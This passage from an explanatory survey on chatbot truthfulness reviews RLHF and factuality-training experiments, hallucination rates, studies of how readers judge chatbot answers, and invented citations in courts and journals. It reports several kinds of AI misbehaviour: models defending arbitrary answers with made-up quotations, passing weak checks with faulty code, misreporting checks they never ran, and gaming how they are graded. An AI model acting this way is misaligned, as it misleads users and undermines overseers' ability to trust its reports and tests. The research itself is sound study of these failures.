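Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the finding in the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the code for the question-answering task cut the passages off so early that, by their estimate, 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the passage. When they reran the training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time, whatever the question, and argued for that answer.

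They then repeated one of the three experiments with a newer model, added a step of written reasoning, and gave both the model and the reward model the full passage. This time RLHF raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. They did not repeat the human study or the programming task, where the code had also cut off about a third of the problems. Wen's team told them that the judge's information was limited by design, since people often judge with limited information. The critics answer that the original paper doesn't mention this.

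The critique weakens the study as evidence about ordinary RLHF but makes it more useful for testing DeVilling's argument. A reward model without access to the passage has no basis for preferring the correct answer, so the reward in that experiment barely depended on whether the answer was true. The trained model picked a letter and defended it with made-up quotations, which is very close to what Frankfurt described. With the passage restored, training on a reward learned from ordinary human preferences made the model much more accurate. So whether RLHF rewards truth depends on what information the judge has.

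### Rating advice after its consequences

Raters can also be misled because they judge an answer before they see its results. A customer who is falsely told that a television has the 8K screen she wants is pleased at first, and learns the truth only after she buys it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) moved the rating to after the purchase. The same group later devised the Bullshit Index.

Waiting for real customers to regret their purchases would be slow and hard to justify ethically, so the team simulated the customers. A language model played the customer, talked to the shopping assistant and chose a product or none. After the simulation showed whether the product met the customer's requirement, the model picked which of two conversations had served the customer better. The simulation can be wrong about the outcome, but its mistakes don't depend on what the assistant told the customer,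 so the assistant gains nothing by raising false hopes.

The researchers tested the method with 200 people, who each shopped with one of two versions of Llama-3-8b. The researchers scored each outcome for "true utility". Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a suitable product was available for $400 scored 0.8. Buyers who learned they had chosen badly could return the item, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

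| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first row matters most for the argument about approval. Customers were equally pleased with both assistants at the end of the conversation, so a company that collected only those ratings could not have told which one was misleading people.

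The effect also spread a little beyond shopping. On the hallucination questions in TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests, the original model averaged 0.44, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.43 and the version trained on later ratings 0.50. The gain is modest, but the training used only shopping conversations. The method suits questions whose answers the customer soon discovers. It would be much harder to simulate the consequences of a wrong answer about a drug interaction or a historical date, because the person who relied on it may never find out.

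### Rewarding correct answers and admissions of ignorance

Factuality training rewards an answer for being right rather than for impressing a rater, so someone or something has to decide whether it is right. Most often, a program compares it with a human-written reference answer. A grading model can also look the claim up, as OpenAI's grader did with web access when the company tested GPT-5.2, according to Aigazine. The easiest source to use is the model's own confidence. *CalibraRL* (2026) uses reference answers to decide whether an answer is correct, but it also estimates the model's confidence by averaging the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote. Confidence alone is a poor substitute for a reference, since a model that has thoroughly learned a common mistake will be confident about it.

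Early methods trained models to admit ignorance by having them imitate examples. In one version of R-Tuning, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, researchers ask the model each training question 256 times. If it never gets the answer right, they replace the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know" and train the model to copy it. The labels depend on what the model knows, so researchers have to produce them again for every model. The labels also go out of date as training changes what the model can answer.

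*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning in which a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1. The training method, GRPO, has the model answer the same question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average.

Suppose the model answers a question four times and one of the answers is "I don't know". If the other three are wrong, the average score is −0.75. The admission scores 0, which is above average, so training makes it more likely. If the other three are right, the average is 0.75 and the admission is below average, so training makes it less likely. Training therefore pushes the model towards admitting ignorance on the questions it would otherwise get wrong. If admissions scored −1, as wrong answers do, all four answers in the first case would score the same and training would not favour any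 of them.

The team trained the models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table gives average percentages across all four sets for Llama-3.1-8B. The remaining answers were some form of "I don't know".

| Training | Wrong, no documents | Correct, no documents | Wrong, with documents | Correct, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original chatbot | 53.1 | 32.1 | 54.1 | 37.7 |
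| Imitating correct answers | 75.2 | 24.8 | 58.9 | 41.1 |
| RLHF | 57.8 | 20.7 | 49.6 | 42.9 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.3 | 36.7 | 47.7 | 52.2 |
| TruthRL | 20.5 | 31.0 | 18.8 | 44.4 |

Rewarding only correct answers produced the most accurate model, and that model almost never answered that it didn't know, as expected from the incentive to guess. Compared with it, the TruthRL model gave about 6 fewer correct answers per hundred questions without documents and 8 fewer with them, but also 43 and 29 fewer wrong answers. RLHF made the model worse without documents and somewhat better with them. The improvement with documents does not fit the view that training for approval always moves a model away from the truth, though RLHF was certainly the less reliable way to improve accuracy.

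When the TruthRL model admitted ignorance, it was mostly right to do so. On the CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, it admitted ignorance 84.5 per cent of the time, while the model rewarded only for correct answers was wrong on nearly all of them. The TruthRL model's error rate also fell from 39.8 to 16.5 per cent on questions that encourage models to pick one of two candidates, such as "Which is larger, A or B?"

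The results depend on how the researchers scored an admission of ignorance. The model admitted ignorance on 33.7 per cent of the CRAG questions when they awarded half a point for it, and on 15.4 per cent when they deducted half a point. The small model also remained overconfident on hard questions. On MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps to answer, it was wrong 16.0 per cent of the time and right 8.2 per cent of the time when it had no documents.

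A reward of this kind builds in one attitude to risk. Training a model to follow a stated threshold would avoid this, if one model can do it. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* describes another method by Damani and colleagues that trains a model to state a calibrated confidence score with each answer. Somebody then has to use the score to decide whether to rely on the answer. *I-CALM* (2026) distinguishes all such training from methods that leave the model unchanged and add a rule for when to withhold its answer. A company can add such a rule to a model it did not train, but the rule can't make the model better at recognising what it doesn't know.

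### Current error rates

Leading developers now publish figures for hallucination and abstention, but they measure very different things. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI tested the model on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error. It recorded whether the new reply contained any error and whether it repeated the reported one. Astra did substantially better on both measures than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the improvement was largest when the models spent little time reasoning. OpenAI warns that these cases are unusually difficult, so the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use. It does not state whether the models could search the web during the test, which could matter a good deal. In the TruthRL experiments, for example, supplying documents raised an untrained Qwen model's accuracy from 22.7 to 38.6 per cent.

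The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI's hallucination rate fell from 12.2 per cent to 4.2 per cent with Astra. If those figures come from the reported conversations, they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user encounters an error.

The earlier GPT-5.2 figures come closer to that, because the test prompts resembled real conversations. Aigazine reports that, in the same test, 0.8 per cent of the model's claims were wrong and 5.8 per cent of its replies contained at least one major error. A reply can make many claims, so even with a low error rate per claim, about one reply in seventeen can contain a major error.

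*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports the model's results on a test of factual knowledge in several languages. The model answered "Unsure" 55.2 per cent of the time and was wrong 12.1 per cent of the time. It was wrong on more than a quarter of the questions it attempted, and right on about a third of all the questions if its other answers were all correct. In another test, which included questions with a false assumption, it rejected the assumption 80 per cent of the time, against 76 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

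Companies ran these tests on their own models, and each test used different questions. The closest thing to a common scale is still the SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and his colleagues, in which four leading models of late 2025 all scored below zero under a rule that deducted three points for each error.

OpenAI's card also reports on false statements about the model's own work, which are closer to Frankfurt's concern than a wrong date is. In one test, the model gets a task that would normally require a web search, but its search tool is broken. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this in its final message ten times as often as Astra. In a set of programming tasks chosen to elicit misbehavior, Sol misrepresented what it had done four times as often as Astra, for example by reporting checks it hadn't run. Claude's claim to have used a calculator would have been a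 failure of this sort. Astra's lower rates suggest that training can reduce such claims, but the card doesn't identify which part of the training was responsible.

### What developers ask for

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave, and says it trains them on a large and varied set of examples of how the document's principles apply. Kalai and his colleagues noted that the company's guidelines rank giving no answer above giving a wrong one. Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, includes truthfulness among its principles. DeVilling objects that in practice "honest" means only "not overtly lying", and that the people who compare replies still prefer the one that looks more helpful.

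DeVilling proposes rewarding a model for wording its claims as firmly as its evidence warrants, a more demanding goal that he distinguishes from calibration. A model that is 70 per cent confident in its answers to 50 questions and gets 35 of them right is perfectly calibrated, but if it phrases every answer as "The answer is X", readers can't tell that they should doubt it. To measure how far a model overreaches, he suggests dividing the firmness of its wording by the strength of its evidence, though he admits that nobody yet has a good way to measure the strength of the evidence.

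He identifies a real gap in TruthRL's reward. It distinguishes correct answers, wrong answers and admissions of ignorance, but gives no credit for "probably". Under that reward, the hotel clerk who thinks the museum is open on Mondays, but isn't sure, would have to choose between saying that it is open and saying nothing useful. OpenAI's test with the broken search tool at least checks what the model tells the user about where its answer came from.

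### Satisfying a checker

Someone who thinks chatbots are bullshitters can accept these results and reply that the models have only learned to satisfy a checker. Wherever the checker is right, a model that satisfies it behaves exactly like one that cares about truth. Frankfurt's bullshitter also pays attention to the facts when he can't get away with ignoring them.

Some evidence supports this reply. Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for writing programs that passed two simple tests, and it became good at passing simple tests. In one example, its faulty program passed every test that the human judges wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The untrained model's program, also faulty, passed 58.3 per cent of the full set. Graders of free text have weaknesses too. OpenAI found that its health benchmarks can give higher scores to longer answers, so it now deducts points for length. It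 also tracks what it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons in writing about how somebody will grade or monitor it. In some cases, the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test.

Even if these models don't care about truth, rewarding them for correct answers can still make their answers depend on the facts, which is what matters to someone asking when the museum opens. Problems arise when the checker misjudges whether an answer is correct, as it did in the programming experiment.

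People also learn accuracy partly from correction. A child gives the answer that earns a tick, and a new hotel clerk may look up the opening hours only because the manager complains when he gets them wrong. We don't conclude that an adult who learned this way merely wants to please a teacher, unless his care stops when the teacher leaves the room or covers only the subjects the teacher used to mark. Unlike a model in factuality training, a child also learns from the consequences of his mistakes, such as missing a bus because he misremembered its time. A model that learns only from a score has no other evidence to correct a checker's mistakes, although the simulated purchases in *RLHS* provide a little.

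It is therefore more useful to ask how far the behaviour carries over to other tasks than how it began. Wei and colleagues trained their TruthRL model only on factual questions, then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Wrong answers fell from 16.3 to 12.7 per cent, and correct ones rose from 83.0 to 84.6 per cent. The model trained by R-Tuning said "I don't know" to 91.3 per cent of the problems and solved 2.4 per cent, although the original model could solve most of them, so it had not learned when to use the phrase. By contrast, the TruthRL model's admissions of ignorance depended at least partly on what it could solve.

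Three judging models also gave TruthRL similar scores on CRAG, marking between 18.2 and 20.2 per cent of its answers wrong, so it had not simply learned the quirks of one judge. But they all judged short answers to questions with known answers, as in training. The results do not show what the model would do in a long reply on a disputed subject with no reference answer, when the user has not invited it to admit ignorance.

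A more telling experiment would use a checker that is sometimes wrong. Researchers could train a model on questions whose reference answers include some common misconceptions, then ask about related facts that it learned before this training. If it repeated the misconceptions and changed the related facts to fit them, it would have learned to give the answers the checker rewards. If it still gave the better-supported answers to questions the checker did not cover, its accuracy would depend on more than the reward. OpenAI already waits until training has finished to build some of its tests of whether models obey restrictions, so that the model cannot have practised on them. A test of truthfulness would need the same precaution, as well as questions where the model has no sign that anyone will check the answer.

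## Experiments on readers of chatbot text

Most people who use a chatbot cannot inspect its activations or look up how its developers rewarded it, so they have to judge its answers from the wording and from what they already know. Psychologists began testing how people judge empty sentences some years before ChatGPT, and researchers have since run related experiments with chatbot answers.

### Rating random sentences

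Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, studied the hearer instead of the speaker. They took sentences from two websites that put random words into grammatical patterns. One site uses words from the tweets of Deepak Chopra, the author of *Quantum Healing*, and the other uses its creator's list of profound-sounding words. A typical sentence is "Imagination is inside exponential space time events". Participants rated how profound each sentence was, from 1 ("not at all profound") to 5 ("very profound"). A person's average rating over ten sentences is their score for "bullshit receptivity".

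In the first study, 279 students gave the random sentences an average rating of 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound. About a quarter of the students gave an average rating above 3. In the second study, people rated vague tweets that Chopra had actually written slightly higher than the random sentences (2.77 against 2.46), and those who rated one kind highly nearly always rated the other highly too.

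The team then compared the scores with other tests and questionnaires. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Measure | Correlation with receptivity | People |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary test | −0.37 | 279 |
| Word problems with a tempting wrong answer | −0.33 | 279 |
| Numeracy | −0.13 | 279 |
| Taking statements such as "A rock lives for a long time" literally | 0.31 | 279 |
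| Religious belief | 0.27 | 279 |
| Paranormal belief | 0.30 | 232 |
| Belief in alternative medicine | 0.24 | 232 |
| Belief in conspiracy theories | 0.17 | 232 |

These are modest relations. A correlation of −0.33 means that the word problems account for about 11 per cent of the variation in receptivity.

People may score high because they fail to notice that a sentence is empty or because they rate everything highly. To separate these, the team added motivational quotations, such as "A wet person does not fear the rain", and subtracted each person's rating of the random sentences from their rating of the quotations. In one study of 114 people, those with a larger difference also did better on reasoning problems (a correlation of 0.23). In the next, with 232 people, the correlation was 0.10 and not statistically significant, though it was 0.19 among people who had not heard of Chopra. Ratings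 of the two kinds of sentence correlated at 0.43, so a good part of receptivity seems to be a general readiness to find things profound.

The participants also had some reason to look for meaning, since nobody warned them that the sentences were random. Pennycook and his colleagues accept that people may naturally assume that a statement in a psychology study means something. The sentences are bullshit in roughly Cohen's sense, but an invented journal article is not, so low receptivity to them would not help the student notice that the article doesn't exist.

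*The Corporate Bullshit Receptivity Scale* (Littrell, 2026) applied a similar method to office language. Its four studies had 1,018 participants (Fortune, 2026), who were workers in the United States and Canada (The Washington Times, 2026). They rated how much "business savvy" was expressed by real quotations from business leaders and by statements that a program had assembled from buzzwords (PsyPost). Nautilus gives the example "we will actualize a renewed level of cradle-to-grave credentialing".

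HR Dive reports that employees who were more receptive to jargon did significantly worse on a test of workplace decision-making. It also says that employees who use jargon may struggle with analytic thinking, but the scale measures how people rate jargon, and those who use it may not be the ones most impressed by it. The correlation also doesn't show that being impressed by jargon causes bad decisions, since weaker reasoning could explain both.

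### How models rate the same sentences

In *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 and five other models rate the profundity of Pennycook's sentences. GPT-4 gave the pseudo-profound ones an average rating of 3.70, while people gave them 2.56. Most of the other models also rated them too highly. The exception, Tk-Instruct, gave low ratings to everything, including the motivational quotations.

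Telling GPT-4 to reason step by step made no difference, but showing it a few examples lowered its ratings to about the human level. The version of Llama-2 trained with RLHF gave consistently higher ratings than the version without it. This hints that training for approval makes a model more credulous, but the evidence is a single pair of models.

The original sentences had been public for years and could have been in GPT-4's training text, so the team made 60 new ones. The ratings did not differ between the two sets. GPT-4 also overrated mundane and motivational statements by about as much as the nonsense, so its error looks more like a general tendency to rate statements too high than an inability to tell the kinds apart. Most of the other models overrated the nonsense more than the other statements.

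The two research teams draw opposite conclusions from nearly the same human score. Herrera-Berg and his colleagues treat 3 as the threshold for profundity, and conclude from an average of 2.56 that people saw through the sentences. Pennycook's team concluded from an average of 2.6 that people largely had not. Pennycook's reading fits the scale better, because 2 already means "somewhat profound". On that reading, people and GPT-4 both failed the test, GPT-4 by a wider margin.

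All of these models are now several generations old. BullshitBench is the nearest recent equivalent, but it tests whether models object to meaningless questions, not how they rate sentences.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In the first experiment in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 122 people in the United States each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

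The researchers also calculated each model's confidence from its answer probabilities, much as in the Bullshit Index. They then measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, using the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Model's own confidence | Readers' confidence |
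|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models contained much more information about which answers were right than their explanations conveyed, so doubtful answers and likely correct ones read much the same.

People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at this. Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions. Deferring to the model was therefore sensible, given how little they knew.

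Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. This is weaker evidence of gullibility than it seems, because the researchers had picked questions evenly across levels of model confidence, which left the models right on only 50 to 63 per cent of them. Somebody used to a more reliable chatbot would reasonably have guessed higher. This doesn't affect the scores in the table, which depend only on how readers ranked the answers.

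People are much better at judging their own answers. In an online experiment reported in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), participants answered 66 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and thought they had answered 70 per cent correctly. A person who recognises the name of a Roman emperor may still realise that she knows little Roman history. When she reads a model's fluent paragraph about that emperor, she has no similar sense of any gaps in the model's information.

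### Length and hedging

Steyvers and his colleagues then showed another 179 people explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", in long, short and very short versions. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the very short ones contained only the answer and the statement of confidence.

Readers trusted the longer explanations more, but did not get better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In RLHF, raters who find length convincing will reward it. As intended, the hedge "I am not sure" lowered readers' confidence more than "I am somewhat sure" did, with all three models.

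In this experiment, the hedges were unrelated to how likely the answer was to be right. To estimate the effect of honest hedging, the researchers analyzed only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's own confidence. In those cases, readers told right answers from wrong ones better than they had with the ordinary explanations. But their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, because learning that an answer is doubtful didn't give them a better one.

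Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable* that publicly available models tended not to express uncertainty, even when they were wrong. When the models were prompted to state their confidence, an average of 47 per cent of their confident answers were wrong. The team also examined human ratings used in post-training and found that people marked down texts that expressed uncertainty, which supports DeVilling's complaint that raters punish doubt.

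Users in Zhou's experiments relied heavily on answers whether or not the wording signalled certainty. This is consistent with the effect of hedges in Steyvers's experiment, because a plain statement already sounds confident. A clerk who says "It's open on Mondays" hardly becomes more convincing by adding that he is sure.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, studied how people use hedged answers. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer, and let them use any source. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional "AI system A", adapted from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. The system was wrong on four of the eight questions. For two of the groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or in impersonal terms ("It's not clear, but…").

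| Group | Same answer as the system (per cent) | Correct (per cent) | Confidence in the system's answers (1 to 5) | Willingness to use it (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 58.4 | 74.2 | | |
| No hedges | 80.9 | 63.9 | 3.95 | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8 | 72.8 | 3.66 | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6 | 67.9 | 3.80 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by about nine points and brought it close to that of people who had no AI system. Differences between impersonal hedges and no hedges were not significant. People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system again, which gives a company that competes for users a reason to avoid such hedges.

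Kim and her colleagues placed the hedges at random, so hedges could not help readers tell which answers were correct, but they did make readers more careful. When the system was wrong, readers in the first-person group answered correctly 52.0 per cent of the time if it hedged and 43.6 per cent if it did not. When the system was right, hedging lowered their accuracy by only three points. People who never saw a hedge answered correctly 33.0 per cent of the time when the system was wrong, which is below the 43.6 per cent, so seeing some hedges may have made readers warier of unhedged answers too.

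Most participants took the hedges to mean that the system had been unable to find a clear answer, but a few suspected that it was protecting itself from blame or trying to appear thoughtful. Hedges can serve those purposes, and the weasel words that Liang and his colleagues counted as bullshit include many of the same phrases.

### Mistaken cues

Readers also rely on cues that have little to do with what they are judging. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022), Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman asked 4,600 people in six experiments whether a person or a program had written a profile for a job, dating or home-rental site. Participants in the three main experiments were right 50 to 52 per cent of the time. Neither payment for accuracy nor immediate feedback helped much.

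The readers didn't guess at random, because they shared the same mistaken ideas. They took mentions of family and use of the first person as signs of a human writer, although both were equally common in human and generated profiles. They were 5 per cent more likely to attribute a profile to a program if it had grammatical errors, although profiles with such errors were 15 per cent less likely to be generated. They also gave too little weight to repetition, which was a useful sign of generated text. A simple rule based only on whether other readers had found a profile nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8 per cent of the time.

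The researchers then trained programs to predict which profiles people would take for human, and used the programs to select machine-written profiles. Participants judged 65.7 per cent of the selected profiles to be human, compared with 51.7 per cent of the profiles people had written.

These experiments tested whether readers could tell who wrote a profile, which doesn't show whether the profile was accurate. They are relevant to bullshit because, in the selection step, text was chosen for its effect on readers, regardless of whether it was true. Frankfurt described advertisers using opinion polls and psychological tests to do the same.

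### Trust in a mostly accurate source

Kim's results show how much depends on a system's error rate. On questions that the system got right, access to its unhedged answers raised people's accuracy from 77.9 to 88.5 per cent, a gain of 10.6 points. On questions it got wrong, accuracy fell from 64.7 to 33.0 per cent, a loss of 31.7 points. If the system is right on a share c of the questions, the average change is

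10.6 × c − 31.7 × (1 − c)

This is positive only if c is more than about 0.75. The figure is rough because it comes from eight questions and assumes that people would trust a better system to the same degree. But it shows why the same habit of accepting answers can be harmful with one chatbot and reasonable with another. All four leading models that Kalai and his colleagues tested on SimpleQA's obscure facts in late 2025 had accuracy below this threshold. Current models probably do much better on everyday questions, so a person who accepts their answers without checking each one is not necessarily gullible.

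Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, while links to sources and self-contradictory explanations made them rely less on the wrong ones. Links help mainly if people open them. In the 2024 medical experiment, participants clicked on a link for about a third of the answers, but said they had used their own reading of the linked sources for about two-thirds. One participant explained that if a link's title agreed with the system's answer, they took the answer to be right.

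That discrepancy is a reason to be cautious about people's reports of their own habits. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of 192 German-speaking users, participants said they often checked answers that mattered to their work or private lives and usually accepted answers to everyday questions. They also said they adjusted their trust as they gained experience. This would be a sensible way to use a source that is mostly right, but self-reports cannot establish that they do it.

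The experiments by Steyvers's and Kim's teams could not show it either. Each participant judged a few dozen answers at most, and neither team asked participants weeks later what they still believed. People also can't learn from experience unless they find out about mistakes, and they may never find out that a date they copied into an essay was wrong.

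## Botshit: people who pass on chatbot answers unchecked

In *Beware of botshit* (*Business Horizons*), Hannigan, McCarthy and Spicer (2024) define "botshit" as made-up chatbot content that a person uncritically uses for a task. For example, someone might copy a wrong date from a chatbot into an essay without checking it, and the essay's readers may not know where the date came from.

### How botshit differs from bullshit

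The business scholars Hannigan and colleagues take from Frankfurt the idea that bullshit is produced without regard for truth. Their example is an employee who invents the evidence for a report and presents it to others. If a chatbot invented the evidence and the employee used it without checking, the report is botshit. They hold that the chatbot is neither lying nor bullshitting, because it has no motive, and that its answer is only "provisional knowledge", which has no effect until somebody uses it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater, by contrast, consider the chatbot's answer bullshit even before anyone uses it.

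Unlike bullshit, botshit has to be untrue. If a student copies two references from a chatbot into her essay without looking them up, and only one of the articles exists, she has been equally careless with both, but only the reference to the nonexistent article is botshit. The word also covers more states of mind than Frankfurt's "bullshit", since people can use an answer uncritically because they trust it or because they don't care whether it is true.

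Hannigan and his co-authors distinguish "intrinsic" botshit, which contradicts the chatbot's training data, from "extrinsic" botshit, which the training data neither support nor refute. If a chatbot with up-to-date data had named Elon Musk as chief executive of X in December 2023, it would have contradicted that data, because Linda Yaccarino held the post. If it had confidently described X's future business model, which was secret, its data could not have confirmed or refuted the description. They think people can catch the first kind of error fairly easily.

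They also draw on research finding that people are more likely to bullshit at work when others expect them to have an opinion and they expect nobody to challenge it. The same conditions probably lead people to pass on a chatbot's answer when they would otherwise have to admit they don't know.

### Two questions and four ways of working

Hannigan and his co-authors suggest that users ask how much it matters that an answer is true, and how easily they can check it. The two questions give four modes of work, each with its own main risk.

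| Mode | How much truth matters | Checking | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented | Little | Hard | Asking what airport security could learn from casinos | Ignorance |
| Authenticated | A great deal | Hard | Planning a large investment in a new industry | Miscalibration |
| Automated | A great deal | Easy | Pre-approving bank loans | Routinization |
| Autonomous | Little | Easy | Answering routine customer enquiries | Black boxing |

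In augmented work, people use a chatbot's answer as raw material for their own ideas. The risk, called ignorance, is that they overlook something useful or harmful in the answer, for instance by dismissing a good suggestion because it came from a chatbot.

The investor doing authenticated work has little to check the chatbot's answer against. She may trust the chatbot too much or too little, so Hannigan and his co-authors advise recording how often its answers turn out to be right, as good forecasters do with their own predictions.

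In automated work, a trained banker still approves each loan, but after hundreds of correct recommendations the banker may stop looking closely. Occasionally doing some of the work by hand should help. In autonomous work, the company leaves enquiries entirely to the chatbot, and its staff may lose track of what the chatbot can't do. The proposed remedy is to make staff learn how it works, although they would find it harder to manipulate if some of its workings stayed hidden from them.

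This advice draws on ideas from risk management, and Hannigan and his co-authors did not test whether it reduces errors. They accept that the modes overlap. The framework also depends on people choosing the right mode for a task before they see the answer. An enquiry that is routine for a company may matter a great deal to the customer who acts on the reply.

A lawyer's citations belong in the automated mode, because they have to be right and a legal database will quickly show whether a case exists. Under the framework, the lawyer should check each citation, which lawyers already knew to do.

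### Invented cases in court

The best-known failure is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that no court had made, with invented quotations. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the decisions, the claimant's lawyers stood by them at first and submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. On 22 June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel in New York ordered two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

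*AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, and a few in which the court only suspected AI use. Charlotin started the database in April 2025, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. It held 1,455 cases in May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November.

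Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the entries on 12 October 2026. Of the 1,492 American entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 in 2026. Courts or regulators imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the 587. Of the lawyers' entries, 158 recorded a sum above $1, and the median was $3,000. The largest was $110,204.38 in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, though such sums can include the other side's legal fees as well as penalties.

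The barrister Matthew Lee had counted 100 suspected or confirmed cases in the United Kingdom by October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Prosecutors have made the same mistake as private lawyers. The Crown Prosecution Service apologised to the High Court in the summer of 2026 for two invented cases in extradition appeals, according to GSMinfo's *У британських судах знайшли десятки справ із вигаданими ШІ законами*, which summarises a Guardian investigation.

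### What a count of cases measures

The number of recorded cases depends on four things:

recorded cases = filings written with AI × share with an invented citation × share where the filer misses it × share where a court notices and records it

The number of cases in Charlotin's database can rise without anyone becoming more careless. Suppose people write 100,000 filings with AI, 10 per cent of the drafts contain an invented citation, the filers miss a fifth of those, and courts record half of what gets through. The database would then contain 1,000 cases. If twice as many people use AI and the programs invent citations half as often, the count is still 1,000. If courts then record three-quarters of the errors instead of half, it rises to 1,500, although filers still miss a fifth. The database contains only the recorded cases, and nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI or how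 many invented citations went unnoticed.

The number of cases worldwide has begun to fall. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth by late November. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered". Some of the fall may disappear as he adds older decisions. The database grew by 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November, more than it held for the fourth quarter, so some of the new entries probably concern earlier months.

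Lawyers may also be making errors that are harder to spot. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors, of which 53 per cent were invented cases, 26 per cent misdescriptions of real cases and 20 per cent false quotations. Anyone can discover that a case doesn't exist by searching for it, but finding a misdescription means reading the decision. If models now invent fewer cases and misdescribe more, the number of errors found could fall faster than the number made. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that the count has fallen, and that the scholar who measured it warns that the risks in litigation now go beyond invented material.

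Controlled tests can at least measure how often the programs invent citations. Researchers at Princeton gave eight generations of free ChatGPT models about 100 legal drafting tasks and checked the more than 8,000 citations they produced. The early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1 invented 6.57 per cent of its citations, a significant step backwards, according to Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*. OpenAI has since released newer models, so the figure may not hold for them. Paid legal research tools that look up documents before answering still hallucinated 17 to 33 per cent of the time in a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

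These rates describe what the programs write, and a careful lawyer would remove the errors before filing. Even a very low error rate leads to court cases if enough people file unchecked drafts.

### Invented references in science

Researchers can measure the problem better in scientific papers, because they can check every reference in a large collection with the same method each year, so a rising rate can't result from readers becoming more suspicious.

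Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and two co-authors examined nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for *Fabricated citations* (2026), a letter to *The Lancet*, and found 4,046 references to nonexistent publications in 2,810 of them. The share of papers with such a reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Maxim Topaz, a researcher at Columbia University, says that 98.4 per cent of the affected papers had been neither corrected nor retracted when his team checked.

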